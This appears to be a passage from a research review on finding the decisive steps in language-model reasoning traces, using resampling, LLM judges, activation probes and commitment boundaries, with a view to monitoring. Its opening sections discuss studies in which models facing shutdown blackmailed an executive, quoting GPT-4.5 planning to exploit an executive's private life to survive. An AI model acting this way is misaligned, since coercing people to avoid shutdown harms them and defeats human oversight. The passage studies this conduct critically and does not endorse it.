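These rates are only a rough guide to the experiments by Macar and colleagues, because they adapted the scenario and studied four open models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1. The relevant rate is the one at the statement's position in the trace, and it has to reach 100% by the end because they chose traces that ended in blackmail. If a survival statement has no average effect, PN is at most about 1% when blackmail is already 99% likely at that point, but PN could be anywhere from 0 to 100% when blackmail is 50% likely.

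The average score can also be low even when a few statements are influential. A statement that raises the blackmail rate from 50% to 79% has a score of about 0.2. If one statement in 100 had that score and the others scored 0.001, the average would be only 0.003.

A model's motive is a separate question from what it wrote in its trace. The legal think tank LawAI reads the blackmail traces as evidence of intent. In one, GPT-4.5 wrote that the threat to its existence made it imperative to act, then planned to exploit an executive's private life. LawAI argues that a court would treat the same words from a human as proof of intent.

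Both readings could be right. The emails announcing the shutdown stay in the prompt for every rollout, so removing a statement about survival from the reasoning leaves the threat in place. The threat could cause the blackmail even if the sentence that mentions it has no effect. To test the motive, researchers would have to compare blackmail rates with and without the threat in the prompt.

### Can a reader find the decisive steps?

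Macar and colleagues acknowledge that resampling currently takes too much compute for real-time monitoring. Having a language model read the trace and pick out the steps that mattered would take far less.

Du and colleagues tested this on mathematics traces from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off. They asked four language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to judge how much each step changed the chance of the final answer. They also trained versions of all four, called critics, on steps whose effects they had already measured by resampling.

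The researchers scored each judge and critic on how well it ranked the consequential steps above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random ranking scores about 0.02. But the measured effects contain sampling error, so even a perfect judge couldn't score 1. To estimate the best achievable score, or noise ceiling, they used half of the rollouts to predict the labels derived from the other half.

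The best untrained judge scored a ninth of the ceiling on familiar problem sets and a sixth on a new one. The critics did better, mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. The ranges below cover both familiar and new problems.

| | Wrong final answer | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' ranking score | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Critics' top 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 55–72% | 8–29% |
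| Noise ceiling | 61–62% | 56–72% |

The critics' success on wrong answers may be partly superficial, because the consequential step there is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise. On correct answers, at least seven in ten of the steps the critics were most confident about were not consequential.

Larger and newer models might judge better, since the untrained judges improved with size. But the critics hardly improved, which suggests that the text contains limited information about which steps mattered. A reader's opinion can help a reviewer decide where to resample, but it can't replace the measurement.

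### Reading the network instead of the text

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's internal values, or activations. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important* used probes to separate steps the model needed from steps the researchers could delete. On sets with equal numbers of each, the probes were right at least 80% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached at most 60% by reading the text. The probes used only the step and what came before it, so they could run while a model was still writing. Removing the earlier text from the input lowered their accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points.

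The 80% comes from the clearer cases, because the researchers left out steps that seemed to influence the answer but turned out to be removable. It would also be much less useful in a search for rare steps. If only 1.8% of steps mattered, as in the traces from Qwen3-1.7B, and a probe classified 80% of both kinds correctly, only about 7% of the steps it flagged would matter. A step that can be deleted from a finished trace may also have changed what the model wrote after it.

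*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* trained probes to predict importance scores from resampling, which is closer to what a reviewer needs. The probes reliably identified important sentences using a tiny fraction of the compute. The paper argues that the scores are therefore more likely to reflect the model's computation than the method used to measure them. But a predicted importance score is not enough to bound PN, because calculating the bounds requires both p and q.

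Probes also depend on the quality of their labels. Jia and Mu trained probes to detect whether a model had bypassed a planted error or carried it forward. The probes beat guessing by 13 to 29 percentage points on balanced samples, but the labels came from a language model and depended heavily on the instructions it was given.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, introduces AttriCoT, a method that estimates the influence of each part of a trace without generating new text. It measures how the earlier parts affect the probability of the later parts that the model wrote. The number of passes through the network grows only in proportion to the number of parts, so the method takes far less compute than resampling every step. But a step can make the recorded wording more likely without making the answer more likely, because other wording might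 lead to the same answer.

### When the model commits to an answer

A reviewer might hope to dismiss everything a model writes after it settles on an answer. To find when models settle, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced three open models to answer after every sentence. They kept only traces in which the model needed its reasoning to answer correctly and became much more confident by the end.

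Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, called the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 43 to 68% of the trace for that model, and often after only 13 to 23% for a Gemma 4 model. The text after the boundary often included expressions of doubt and rechecking, but the models' confidence stayed high.

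Scalena and colleagues then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for a set of competition problems. In one version they changed numbers only after the boundary, and in the other they changed numbers up to the boundary and cut off the rest of the trace.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged: after the boundary | Answer unchanged: up to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
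| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The paper concludes that the later text has little or no influence on the answer. But changing half of the numbers in that text changed the answer 28% of the time, so the model was still using it. The comparison also favours the paper's conclusion, because a model given an altered ending could still rely on the intact opening, while a model given an altered opening had no other text to rely on.

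The boundary also differs from the point where the model's eventual answer became likely. In the base-16 problem, for example, the share of free rollouts that reached the right answer jumped at the plan to convert to decimal, long before the model could have answered correctly if forced to answer immediately. This difference may also explain why Scalena and colleagues found sudden jumps, while the studies that let models finish their reasoning often found gradual increases.

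Computing the boundary requires forcing an answer after every sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect the boundary from activations. Stopping the reasoning when a probe fired shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. But the probes found the exact sentence in at most 27% of traces, and in some tests they fired too early in about a fifth of traces. The probes are therefore accurate enough to save computation, but not to identify the sentence that decided an outcome.

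A reviewer who thinks a model's answer was already settled by some point in the trace can test this by running rollouts from that point and letting the model finish its reasoning in each one. If 59 rollouts all give the recorded answer, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the chance of a different answer from that point is at most 5%.
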